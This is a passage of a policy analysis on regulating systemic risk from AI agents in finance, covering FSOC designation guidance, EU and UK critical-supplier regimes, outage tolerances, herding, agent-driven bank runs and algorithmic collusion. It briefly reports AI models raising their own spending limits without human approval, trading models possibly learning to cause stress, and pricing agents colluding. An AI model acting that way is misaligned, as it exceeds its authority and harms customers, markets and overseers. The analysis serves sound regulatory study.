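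The 2026 proposal would use two levels of harm. A "risk" under section 112 would mean possible "significant damage" to the economy and would justify monitoring and talking to regulators. A "threat" under section 113 would require "severe damage". The council asked the public what criteria or metrics it should use to decide whether damage is severe, so the term has no measurable threshold yet.

Under the activities-first approach, the council would look for a dangerous practice across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with it. If they did too little, the council could use section 120 to publicly recommend stricter standards. A regulator must adopt the standards or explain in writing why it won't, much as in Britain. The council would designate a firm only if these steps were inadequate. It argues that restricting one firm may push a risky practice towards its competitors. Crockett's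 point about shared exposures supports this argument, because designating one firm does little about a weakness that hundreds share.

The likelihood assessment would require the council only to examine what could cause distress and use the result in weighing the benefits of designation. The council would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) traces both this step and the cost-benefit analysis to the 2019 guidance and the MetLife ruling.

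The cost-benefit analysis would be the harder requirement. The Federal Reserve writes the standards for a firm only after the council has designated it, so the council would have to estimate the cost of rules that don't exist yet. For firms with bank-like activities, it might use the rules for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets as a stand-in. The benefits are even less certain. If a designation would cost the firm and its customers $200 million a year, and the crisis it might prevent would cost $1 trillion, the designation would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of the crisis by 0.02 percentage points, or one crisis in 5,000 years. No historical record could show whether it does, so the council could justify either decision by slightly changing the effect it assumes.

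The council would also name steps the firm or its regulators could take to avoid designation, and would generally expect them to address material risks within 180 days. It concedes that putting activities first and weighing costs may delay its response to a threat that designation would address better.

The proposal would widen the council's remit in one respect. The council would count impediments to economic growth and economic security among the financial system's vulnerabilities, and would consider whether regulation itself endangers stability by holding back growth. In Britain, concern for growth limits what the Financial Policy Committee may do for the sake of stability, whereas the American council could treat weak growth as part of the case that stability is at risk and cite stability as a reason to loosen rules. Congress would not have to amend the Act, because it never specified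 what stability excludes.

The council voted unanimously for the proposal, according to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026), and took comments until 14 May. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the 15 July meeting records that staff presented the comments and that the council would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers the next meeting on 29 September, does not mention the guidance. The council had announced no final version by early October 2026, so the 2023 guidance still applied.

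### Paralysis or correction

One reading of this history is that a vague mandate led to paralysis. The council had to prove a hypothetical collapse to a standard it had written itself, and when it lost in court it stopped trying. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 fits this reading, because the council designated no companies even though it had lowered its standard and most of its members did not object to designation in principle.

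That evidence is weaker than it looks, because only about 14 months passed between the new guidance and the change of president, and the council had taken longer than that to review MetLife. Its members may also have believed that no firm met even the lower standard. None of the four firms has failed since its release, but crises are so rare that a decade without a failure is weak evidence that the council was right to release them.

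Congress had tried to guard against inaction bias. Section 112 requires every voting member to sign a yearly statement to Congress saying either that they believe the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to ensure stability, or what more they think is necessary. A member can comply by signing the first version, and designations dwindled despite the statements.

The opposite reading is that the system corrected an overreach. The council had put insurers under a supervisor that mostly deals with banks, without estimating how likely they were to fail or what the change would cost them. A judge found the council's reasoning inadequate, voters chose a president who preferred a different approach, and his appointees adopted it. At the March 2026 meeting, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould argued that a cost-benefit analysis lets the council check whether bank-like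 regulation would reduce the risk it has identified. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported that Gould had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and urged the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would write a preference for alternatives to designation into law. Those who might face designation thus had a strong interest in the new reading, though that doesn't make it wrong.

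The correction reading is right that elected governments should be able to change course, but it has more trouble with the way they did so. The council has changed the meaning of "threat" from "significant damage" to "severe damage" to "substantially impair", and now proposes to change it back (Debevoise, *Back to the Future*, 2026), while the firms and the economy have changed much less. A rule it adopted in 2019 requires it to consult the public before replacing its guidance, and it must give reasons for departing from that guidance. These duties slow each reversal but don't prevent further ones.

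### How much the wording explains

The statute's wording didn't change, so it can't by itself explain why designations stopped. GE Capital was released mainly because it chose to shrink, which suggests that designation can work even when it doesn't last. MetLife won its release in court, where the judge's main criticism was that the council had ignored its own guidance. Politics most likely explains Prudential's release and the lack of designations under Trump. The wording contributed by letting each council set a new threshold without going back to Congress, and the rule that the chair must vote in favour gave each president a veto.

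For banks, by contrast, Dodd-Frank set a precise trigger. It automatically applied stricter standards to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. No council could reinterpret that number, so loosening it took an Act of Congress. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to some banks above $100 billion. Politics changed the precise rule too, but through a public vote by legislators who had to answer for it. The precise threshold did not guarantee a good result. Silicon Valley Bank had just over $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, and the authorities protected all its depositors to stop the panic spreading.

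Vague words don't always lead to unstable decisions, either. In 2012 the council designated eight financial market utilities, the clearing houses and payment systems that banks and traders use to settle with one another. The legal definition for these also depends on an undefined threat to the stability of the financial system, yet all eight designations still stood a decade later. One reason may be that designation can bring benefits, such as access to an account at the Federal Reserve, that make a lawsuit less attractive. Another may be that it is easy to see what a clearing house does and what would stop if it closed. The utilities therefore lend some support to listing functions in a law about AI agents.

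### Designating the makers of agents

The objective already extends beyond finance, but the council could not use its strongest power, designation under section 113, against a typical AI developer. That power covers only non-bank financial companies, which must get at least 85% of their revenue or assets from financial activities. The council can still study the danger of a shared model under section 112. In July 2026 its members heard from its AI working group and were briefed on four roundtables with industry.

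A legislature that copied section 113 into an AI law with a wider perimeter would face other difficulties. The developer of the model that swaps days and months remains solvent, so the distress test would not cover it. The supervisor would need the activities test, on which the council has never based a designation. A standard of "severe damage to the broader economy" would probably exclude the faulty update and might exclude a loss of human control until it was too late to act. An activities-first rule assumes that a regulator already covers the activity. Many uses of AI agents would have no such regulator, and for those cases the council's proposal provides for a report to Congress recommending legislation.

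The council expects firms to deal with a risk within 180 days, but a security cascade could spread through an ecosystem much faster. Dodd-Frank has an emergency route, section 113(f), which the proposal leaves intact. An AI law would need one too, with its own trigger. In 2010 Congress left the council to define "threat", and without a trigger an AI council could have to agree on a definition during an attack.

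## EU and UK rules for critical technology suppliers to finance

The American council had to argue that a firm's financial distress could damage the whole economy. Legislators in the European Union and Britain have since given financial regulators the narrower task of overseeing the technology companies that banks and insurers could not easily do without. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the British rules for "critical third parties" have both applied since January 2025. They are the nearest existing model for a mandate against outages of AI agents, although neither was designed for AI. Under both, regulators consider what would happen if a supplier's service stopped, whether or not the supplier is short of money.

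### How the EU chooses critical suppliers

Any outside company that provides cloud computing, software, data analytics or network infrastructure to a financial firm counts as a supplier under DORA. Only suppliers that regulators designate as critical come under EU-level oversight, as RegTech Analyst explains in *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly designate them.

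The authorities apply four criteria, according to *DORA* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The first is how badly a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services, given the number and size of the firms that use it. The second is how important those firms are, so serving one of the largest international banks counts for more than serving a small insurer. The third is how far firms rely on the supplier for critical functions, including through subcontractors. The fourth is how hard the supplier would be to replace, either because there are few alternatives or because moving data and work elsewhere would be slow and expensive.

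Because the criteria include subcontractors, an AI developer could meet them without a contract with any bank, for example if 40 banks buy agents from 40 vendors that all build on the developer's model.

EU regulators can rely largely on records to decide which technology suppliers are critical to finance. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities collected these registers, assessed which suppliers were critical, and let suppliers object before the decision became final.

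The authorities published their first list of 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* adds IBM, Orange, Tata Consultancy Services, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group.

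Companies that mainly develop AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had still not been designated as critical suppliers under DORA in December 2026, according to *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable. Under DORA, an AI company could also apply for designation instead of waiting for regulators to choose it.

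Basing designation on how much firms already use a supplier makes decisions easier to defend but delays them. Francesco Mazzaferro, who heads the secretariat of the European Systemic Risk Board, told the Paris event that AI companies would become eligible as financial institutions made wider use of their technology. By then, the banks may have dismissed the staff who could have done the work by hand.

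### What the lead overseer can and cannot order

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier. It can demand documents, interview staff, inspect premises and ask for reports on what the supplier has done about earlier findings. If the supplier doesn't cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €365 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum is €10 million a day.

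The lead overseer can recommend changes to a supplier's service but cannot order them. If inspectors find that a cloud company keeps its main and backup systems in the same building, the overseer can recommend separating them, and the company has 60 days to agree or explain its refusal. A refusal carries no penalty, although the overseer can make it public. The strongest pressure comes through the supplier's customers. As a last resort, national regulators can require banks to suspend their use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risk, or to end their contracts.

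Using that last resort would interrupt the service the law exists to protect, so regulators would hesitate to use it against a supplier that banks cannot replace. The power is therefore weakest against the suppliers that best fit the criteria for being critical.

### The British test

Under section 312L of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier as critical only if, in its opinion, "a failure in, or disruption to" the supplier's services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. An activity is essential if the UK economy, or the stability of or confidence in the financial system, depends on it.

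Like the American test, this one leaves stability undefined and requires no estimate of how likely a failure is. It is also easier to meet, because confidence can suffer without severe damage to the economy. A one-day outage of several banks' apps might be enough. But designation burdens a supplier less than it would have burdened MetLife, since oversight covers only the resilience of certain services and not the company's capital. In HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), the first four companies designated all expressed support for the aims of the regime or for working with regulators, though statements made on the day of an announcement are weak evidence of how they will behave under inspection.

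The procedure takes about six months. According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, it will usually start with a recommendation from a regulator. The Treasury then writes to the supplier, which has three months to respond. The Treasury decides within another three months.

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee designated suppliers. Suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, including acting with integrity, managing risks effectively and being open with regulators. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares these rules to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms. More detailed duties cover scenario testing, self-assessments and reporting serious incidents in stages to regulators and affected customers. Compare the Cloud's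 *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* also lists reviews by outside experts.

UK regulators can direct a designated supplier to do something or to stop doing it, a power the EU's lead overseer lacks. They can also make binding rules and take enforcement action, as the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* sets out.

### Eighteen months without a designation

These duties took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, and the Treasury designated none for 18 months. The regime therefore covered no suppliers when a major cloud outage hit financial firms in October 2025.

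In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, criticised the delay and found British financial firms "overly reliant" on a few American technology companies. The committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and on the regulators to run stress tests for shocks caused by AI, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026).

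The replies appeared in the spring. In a letter, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the suggestion that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden, 2026). The Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026 (*TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, gave the Bank some credit but told Computer Weekly that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury".

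Her distinction was fair, because regulators can recommend a designation but only the Treasury can make one. With a six-month procedure, the Treasury could have finished its first round by mid-2025. It might reply that a hasty designation would have been easier to challenge. Any harm from that caution is hard to judge, though, because nobody can tell whether oversight would have shortened any outage.

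The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the European or British arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, for its investment platform Aladdin, and Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide data, payments and other services to financial firms. This brought the total to nine, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

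None of the nine designated firms is a stand-alone AI developer, so the Treasury had met the committee's demand for cloud providers but not fully for AI. The committee welcomed the July designations and said that specific AI firms might also need designating, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). All four cloud companies also sell access to AI models, which narrows the gap. But the regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic, and the Treasury's announcement did not specify whether these include AI models.

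### Impact tolerances, step by step

Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and having contingency plans even when a supplier has been designated as critical, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Separate British rules, which firms had to meet in full by March 2025, also require banks to set impact tolerances.

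A firm first identifies its important services, such as paying wages, whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or endanger the firm or the markets. For each service, the firm sets the maximum disruption it could tolerate. This limit must include a length of time and can include other measures, such as the number of customers affected. The firm has to assume that the disruption has already happened, so its likelihood doesn't affect the limit. A court faulted the American council for a similar assumption, but here the assumption only requires the firm to plan for an outage.

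The firm then maps everything the service needs, including people, processes, technology, premises, information and whatever outside suppliers provide. It tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. If it couldn't, it has to fix the weakness, perhaps by adding a second supplier.

Suppose a bank uses AI agents to check and release its customers' payments, and all the agents run on a model from one outside developer. Customers submit 2,000 payments an hour, day and night, and the agents can handle up to 3,000. The bank decides that no payment should wait more than four hours, because after that some workers go unpaid and some house purchases fall through. It traces its dependencies from the agents to the vendor that configured them, the developer of the model, and the cloud company that hosts it. For the test, it assumes the model is unavailable for two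 days.

Without a fallback, the bank breaches its tolerance after four hours, and the disruption lasts much longer than the outage. When the model returns, 96,000 payments are waiting. More keep arriving, so the agents reduce the queue by only 1,000 an hour and take another four days to clear it. If the bank handles payments in order, one submitted *s* hours after the failure waits 48 − *s*/3 hours. The wait doesn't fall to four hours until five and a half days after the failure.

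The table compares this with two cases in which the bank can switch to another developer's model within three hours. In the first, the replacement can handle the bank's full load. In the second, dozens of banks that used the same failed model switch at once, and the replacement can handle only 1,000 of this bank's payments an hour until the original model returns.

| The bank's position | Longest wait | Payments that wait more than four hours |
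|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 48 hours | 264,000 |
| Replacement model with full capacity | 3 hours | None |
| Replacement model shared with many other banks | 25.5 hours | 172,000 |

Banks that each test their plans alone could all honestly report that they expect no late payments and can stay within their tolerances. In a real disruption they would all be wrong, because their plans rely on the same spare capacity. Only a supervisor that compared the plans would notice this. The European Systemic Risk Board has worked on tolerances for the whole financial system, which would address this problem for cyber attacks.

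Staff could still process some payments by hand. If 400 of the 2,000 hourly payments are urgent, a team that can release 500 an hour would keep the urgent ones on time. But the bank would need to have kept and trained that team, and paid for it even in years without an outage.

Switching between models is also harder than switching between clouds. Form3 told The Paypers that it runs its payment software on several clouds at once, so that payments keep moving when one provider fails. The same program should behave the same way on every cloud, but two AI models may make different decisions about the same payment. A bank that wanted to switch between two models would have to test its agents on both, and retest them whenever either developer changed its model.

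### How long real outages last

Recovery can take much longer than the repair, as it did in the AWS outage of 20 October 2025. Amazon traced the outage to an automated system that updates internet addresses for one of its databases in Northern Virginia. Two copies of a program interfered with each other and left the database with no address, so other software could not find it. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, which would have been within the bank's tolerance. But many other Amazon services depended on the database, and the system that starts new servers built up a backlog, so full recovery took about 15 hours.

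Customers of Lloyds and other British banks had trouble reaching their accounts that day, although the fault was in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as a sign that British finance depends heavily on a few suppliers. The Treasury has since designated Amazon's European cloud company, but to prevent a similar outage, a regulator would need to ask about equipment in Virginia.

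Google and Microsoft both had outages after the EU and UK had designated them as critical suppliers. CNA reported that a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and that a Microsoft outage the following month lasted 24 hours. These cases show that a bank that can tolerate only four hours of disruption needs a plan that works without its supplier. They don't show that oversight has failed, because it had only just begun and is meant to limit the effects of outages as well as prevent them.

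Model developers have similar failures. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services went down after its engineers installed a monitoring tool that overloaded the systems controlling its servers. The overload also blocked the engineers from removing the tool. Service returned in stages, and full recovery took about four hours and 20 minutes. A payment service that relied on OpenAI alone could have exceeded its tolerance for disruption that day.

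### Supply chains that nobody controls

The third step, mapping, is likely to cause the most trouble for users of agents. A bank can map a conventional payment system because its parts change only when someone changes them. An agent chooses which services it uses, so on Tuesday it may depend on one that nobody at the bank had heard of on Monday. Reed and colleagues also point to research on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. A bank's test in January may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent behaves in June.

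Reed and colleagues argue that no single organisation controls the whole AI supply chain. Developers and vendors may keep known risks confidential or be unaware of those they have created. Contracts can help a little. FCA rules already require banks to have outsourcing suppliers promise, among other things, to disclose problems that could affect the service and to give auditors and regulators access. But AI suppliers will probably resist making promises about agents whose actions they can't predict, and a contract can't make a supplier disclose risks it doesn't know about.

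Reed and colleagues think the British regime is a step forward because it reaches suppliers directly. They expect all the major model developers to become candidates for designation once their models are entrenched in British finance. They also see weaknesses, since foreign governments may object when Britain regulates their companies, and developers could face overlapping demands from many countries. British and EU regulators have signed a memorandum on sharing information, which should reduce duplication between those two regimes.

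Their main worry is that regulators may lack the expertise to combine what they learn from banks and suppliers into a picture of the whole system. The researchers suggest the law might require the large AI companies to do this analysis. Microsoft funded the research, although the views are the researchers' own, and an arm of Microsoft is among the designated suppliers. The suggestion would also have the companies judge risks they helped to create. A supervisor could use the companies' technical knowledge and still draw its own conclusions, as bank supervisors do when they check a bank's own risk models.

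Outside finance, it would be harder to work out which suppliers the rules should cover than to apply the duties themselves. EU regulators could identify critical suppliers because financial firms were already under supervision and had to keep registers of their contracts. A hospital or supermarket that runs its agents on the same model as a bank does not have to keep such a register under these rules. Under a general law on AI agents, regulators would first need to find out which essential work depends on which model, and the reporting alone would be a considerable burden on small users.

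### A service that works and does harm

These regimes are a good model for dealing with outages because continuity is easy to measure. For example, a supervisor can check whether payments went out within four hours. But an agent can process every payment on time and still send some to the wrong place, which would not breach a tolerance based only on hours of interruption.

Banks can add measures other than time to their tolerances, and British suppliers must also report incidents that seriously endanger the integrity or confidentiality of their customers' data. A supervisor could build on this by requiring a limit on wrong payments alongside the limit on late ones. Such a limit works when someone can quickly tell that a payment was wrong, but less well when the agent's decision was a matter of judgement, such as refusing a loan or choosing a supplier.

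A time limit can even encourage a bank to leave a faulty agent running, since the limit starts to run when the agent is switched off. Suppose each delayed payment costs £2 and each misdirected payment causes an unrecoverable loss of £500. Stopping the agents in the earlier example would delay 2,000 payments an hour, at a cost of £4,000. Leaving them on would cost more than that if they misdirected more than eight payments an hour, or 0.4%. A manager watching only the four-hour limit might still keep the agents running at an error rate of 2%, which would lose £20,000 an hour.

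DORA and the British regime treat the loss of a service mainly as something to avoid, whereas American bills on loss of control deal with shutdown powers directly. A mandate against outages therefore needs a rule for deliberate shutdowns. The rule could let a bank exceed its tolerance for disruption when it switches off an agent for safety, provided that the bank reports the reason and has kept a fallback for urgent payments. Without those conditions, a bank could relabel an ordinary failure as a precaution.

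## AI agents in markets, payments and bank deposits

An economic shock can happen while every supplier's service is running and every bank is within its impact tolerance. Agents built on similar models could all sell at once, or move deposits out of a bank faster than it can raise cash. Agents that make payments or set prices could repeat an error thousands of times, or learn to keep prices high together. American regulators have already dealt with one fast crash involving older trading programs, and they did so without a new objective from Congress.

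### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, published joint findings on the flash crash that September. At 2:32 pm, on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought the first contracts and then sold them, largely to one another. That trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster into a falling market. In one 14-second period the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

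At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Many shares kept falling, because the firms that normally trade them had paused their programs when prices looked wrong. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their values a few minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

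The United States already had a rule for halting trading across the whole market, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and a 10% fall after 2:30 pm would not have stopped trading. In June 2010 the SEC approved exchange rules that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if they moved 10% within five minutes. In November it required brokers to check customers' orders before they reach an exchange. It also approved a ban on the placeholder quotes that had produced trades at a penny. In 2012 it approved price bands for individual shares and lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

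The SEC needed no new objective for any of this. Since 1975 the Securities Exchange Act had directed it to have regard to "the maintenance of fair and orderly markets" when shaping the national trading system. The Act also gave it power over exchanges' rules and brokers' controls. The SEC already regulated the relevant firms and had suitable powers, so it only had to write the technical rules.

A price threshold triggers the new halts, so they also work when the cause of a crash is unknown. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. The 2010 staff findings had not identified him. A rule that required the SEC to establish the cause before acting would have been useless that afternoon.

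Trading halts have limits, however. They stopped the whole market for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020, as intended. But on 24 August 2015, exchanges paused individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Many of those securities were funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price the funds. Halts also require a price to watch and an exchange that can stop trading, and bank deposits have neither.

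### Agents that trade alike

Suppose many investment firms use agents that rely on the same few models. When surprising news arrives, the agents read it within seconds and reach the same conclusion. They sell the same shares, and the price drops. The fall breaches loss limits at other firms, whose agents also sell. The usual bargain hunters stay away because their agents have interpreted the news the same way.

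Even a weak correlation between agents' decisions can cause a large imbalance between buying and selling. Suppose 10,000 agents each react to the same news by buying or selling £1 million of the same shares. If each decides independently, with even odds, purchases and sales mostly cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about £100 million (the square root of 10,000, times £1 million). If they all decide alike, the imbalance is £10 billion. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is only 0.1, it is typically about £3.2 billion. A supervisor who compared agents in pairs would find that they agreed 55% of the time, against 50% by chance, and might wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

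Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned of this kind of herding in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he was concerned about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had raised a similar concern in April 2025, and added that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

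The most detailed official analysis comes from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the board's scientific committee, matches 11 existing features of AI against five sources of systemic risk and links model uniformity to four of them. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that herding is older than AI, since risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks and four suppliers provide more than half of financial risk management systems. They add that people tend to abandon an algorithm quickly once they see it make a mistake, so the discovery of a flaw in a popular model could make investors drop everything it had recommended at once.

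All of this is conjecture about today's AI agents, and Cecchetti and colleagues call their list of features speculative. They report that asset managers mainly use AI to support decisions that people make, and that the few funds that advertise their use of AI have performed no better or worse than others. Flash crashes have so far done limited damage, and prices have quickly returned to earlier levels.

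Simulations give some reason to doubt that agents will herd. In 2025 two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, had language models repeat classic laboratory experiments on trading. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than human participants had. However, the researchers could induce them to herd by telling them to maximise profit, as most investors would. Participants in such experiments also receive different private information, whereas real agents may all use the same model to read the same news.

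Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has asked whether AI trading calls for market-wide trading halts. American share trading has them, but much trading in bonds and currencies takes place directly between dealers and their customers, so no single exchange could halt it. Cecchetti and colleagues think that authorities may need to apply circuit breakers more widely and more often, probably with AI tools of their own. They advise setting thresholds carefully, because markets can become unstable as prices approach a threshold, and trading may move to countries without one.

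### Deposits that leave in minutes

Banks fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. This works because most customers leave their money in the bank. Cecchetti and colleagues explain that deposit insurance normally makes customers indifferent to their bank's health. But if something alarms customers, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank can't sell its loans fast enough to pay them all.

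An agent could remove much of the delay in moving deposits. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reported that Barr said in his Milan speech that an agent could notice a better rate elsewhere, or a sign of trouble, and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, runs could develop within minutes, before banks could manage their cash or regulators could step in.

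Suppose a bank has €100 billion of household deposits. International rules require banks to hold enough liquid assets for a month of stress, and typically assume that between 5% and 10% of such deposits leave in that time. If the 5% rate applies to half of the bank's deposits and the 10% rate to the other half, it must hold €7.5 billion of liquid assets. Suppose also that agents manage €12 billion of the deposits and move it all out at a steady rate over ten minutes. The bank runs out of liquid assets after six minutes and 15 seconds. It could borrow from the central bank against its mortgages, but even with the paperwork ready, the loan takes two hours.

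If the bank could spread the same transfers over four hours, only €6 billion would have left by the time the loan arrived, and the bank could pay everyone. The bank loses €12 billion either way, so the outcome depends on how fast the money leaves. But slowing transfers may cause panic among customers who hear that their bank is holding back payments, and it would delay some payments for house purchases and wages.

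Deposit insurance solves only part of this problem, because it reassures customers who fear that their bank will fail but gives an agent looking for a better rate no reason to leave the money where it is. A saver with €20,000 would gain €40 a year from a rate 0.2 percentage points higher. Few people would spend an evening switching banks for that, but an agent could switch with almost no effort. Savers would benefit, and the money would stay in the banking system, so other banks or the central bank could lend it back. However, a bank that lost its deposits in ten minutes would need that loan very quickly.

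No one has yet observed AI agents causing a bank run. The closest case is the run on Silicon Valley Bank, in which people decided to withdraw. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. Many customers were technology companies that shared investors and heard the same warnings. BTC-Echo's *Bankansturm in Minuten*, from a German cryptocurrency news service, notes that smartphone banking and social media sped up the withdrawals. The article's inference that agents would also remove human reaction time is reasonable.

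### Errors and collusion in payments and pricing

Evidence of problems in payments is more direct. Barr said large banks were already finding agents that tried to act in customers' accounts, and the banks couldn't verify whether the agents were genuine or had the customer's consent. According to Infobae, he named no banks and gave no figures, so the size of the problem is unknown.

BTC-Echo also reported a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets without human approval. The wallets came from Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar. The test shows a weakness in one kind of wallet but provides little evidence about bank accounts, where the bank usually sets the limit. It suggests that a spending limit gives little protection if the agent has the authority to change it.

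On 1 August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to American exchanges, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later fined Knight for breaking a rule on checking orders that the regulator had adopted after the flash crash. The errors disrupted trading for other investors, but Knight bore most of the loss. If hundreds of firms had installed the same faulty agent, the error would have been a problem for the whole market.

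Pricing agents can collude without any agreement. Suppose two sellers each let an agent set prices and learn from the results. When one agent cuts its price, the other follows, and both earn less. After many rounds, each agent learns that cutting its price lowers its profit, and prices settle above the competitive level. Emilio Calvano and three co-authors produced this behaviour in simulations in 2020, using simple learning programs that never communicated. Stephanie Assad and co-authors studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017, and found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. The researchers inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in how they set prices, so the evidence is good but indirect.

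A stability mandate probably should not cover this kind of collusion. Prices can stay high and steady for years, so customers overpay without any disturbance that a supervisor could call a shock. Competition authorities are better placed to deal with it, although the laws they enforce generally require an agreement between firms, and the software can collude without one. Collusion in trading is different because it can move prices that other investors rely on. In February 2025, Barr suggested that profit-seeking agents might converge on coordinated manipulation that feeds asset bubbles and crashes (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped*).

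### Controls on one agent and on many

Barr asked for strict authentication of agents, the customer's explicit consent to each action, technical limits on what an agent can do, and rules that make agents respect norms and values. Besides addressing fraud, requiring customers to approve every transfer would again limit how fast money leaves a bank to the speed at which people respond to requests. But people use agents to avoid such requests, and many would probably approve them without reading or ask for a standing permission.

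The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, took a similar approach in June 2026. Its consultation on responsible adoption of AI (FSB, 2026) proposed a "menu" of 12 sound practices for financial institutions, with case studies, and asked for comments by 22 July. Four practices cover company-wide governance, including the board's role. The other eight cover AI systems from first proposal to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

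The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October and strengthened the advice on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported that the FSB now calls for closer human oversight of riskier uses and for clear triggers that tell an agent when to seek human approval. The FSB also removed a line telling firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change matters because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may assume that it would question an absurd instruction.

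The practices are advisory and apply to each institution separately. The FSB reasoned in its consultation that responsible adoption reduces risks across the financial system. That is true of errors and unauthorised payments, but less convincing for herding and deposit runs because, as Borio argued, sound institutions don't guarantee a sound system. An approval trigger might slow a wave of selling, but not if the people asked to approve the sales had all seen the same news and agreed to them.

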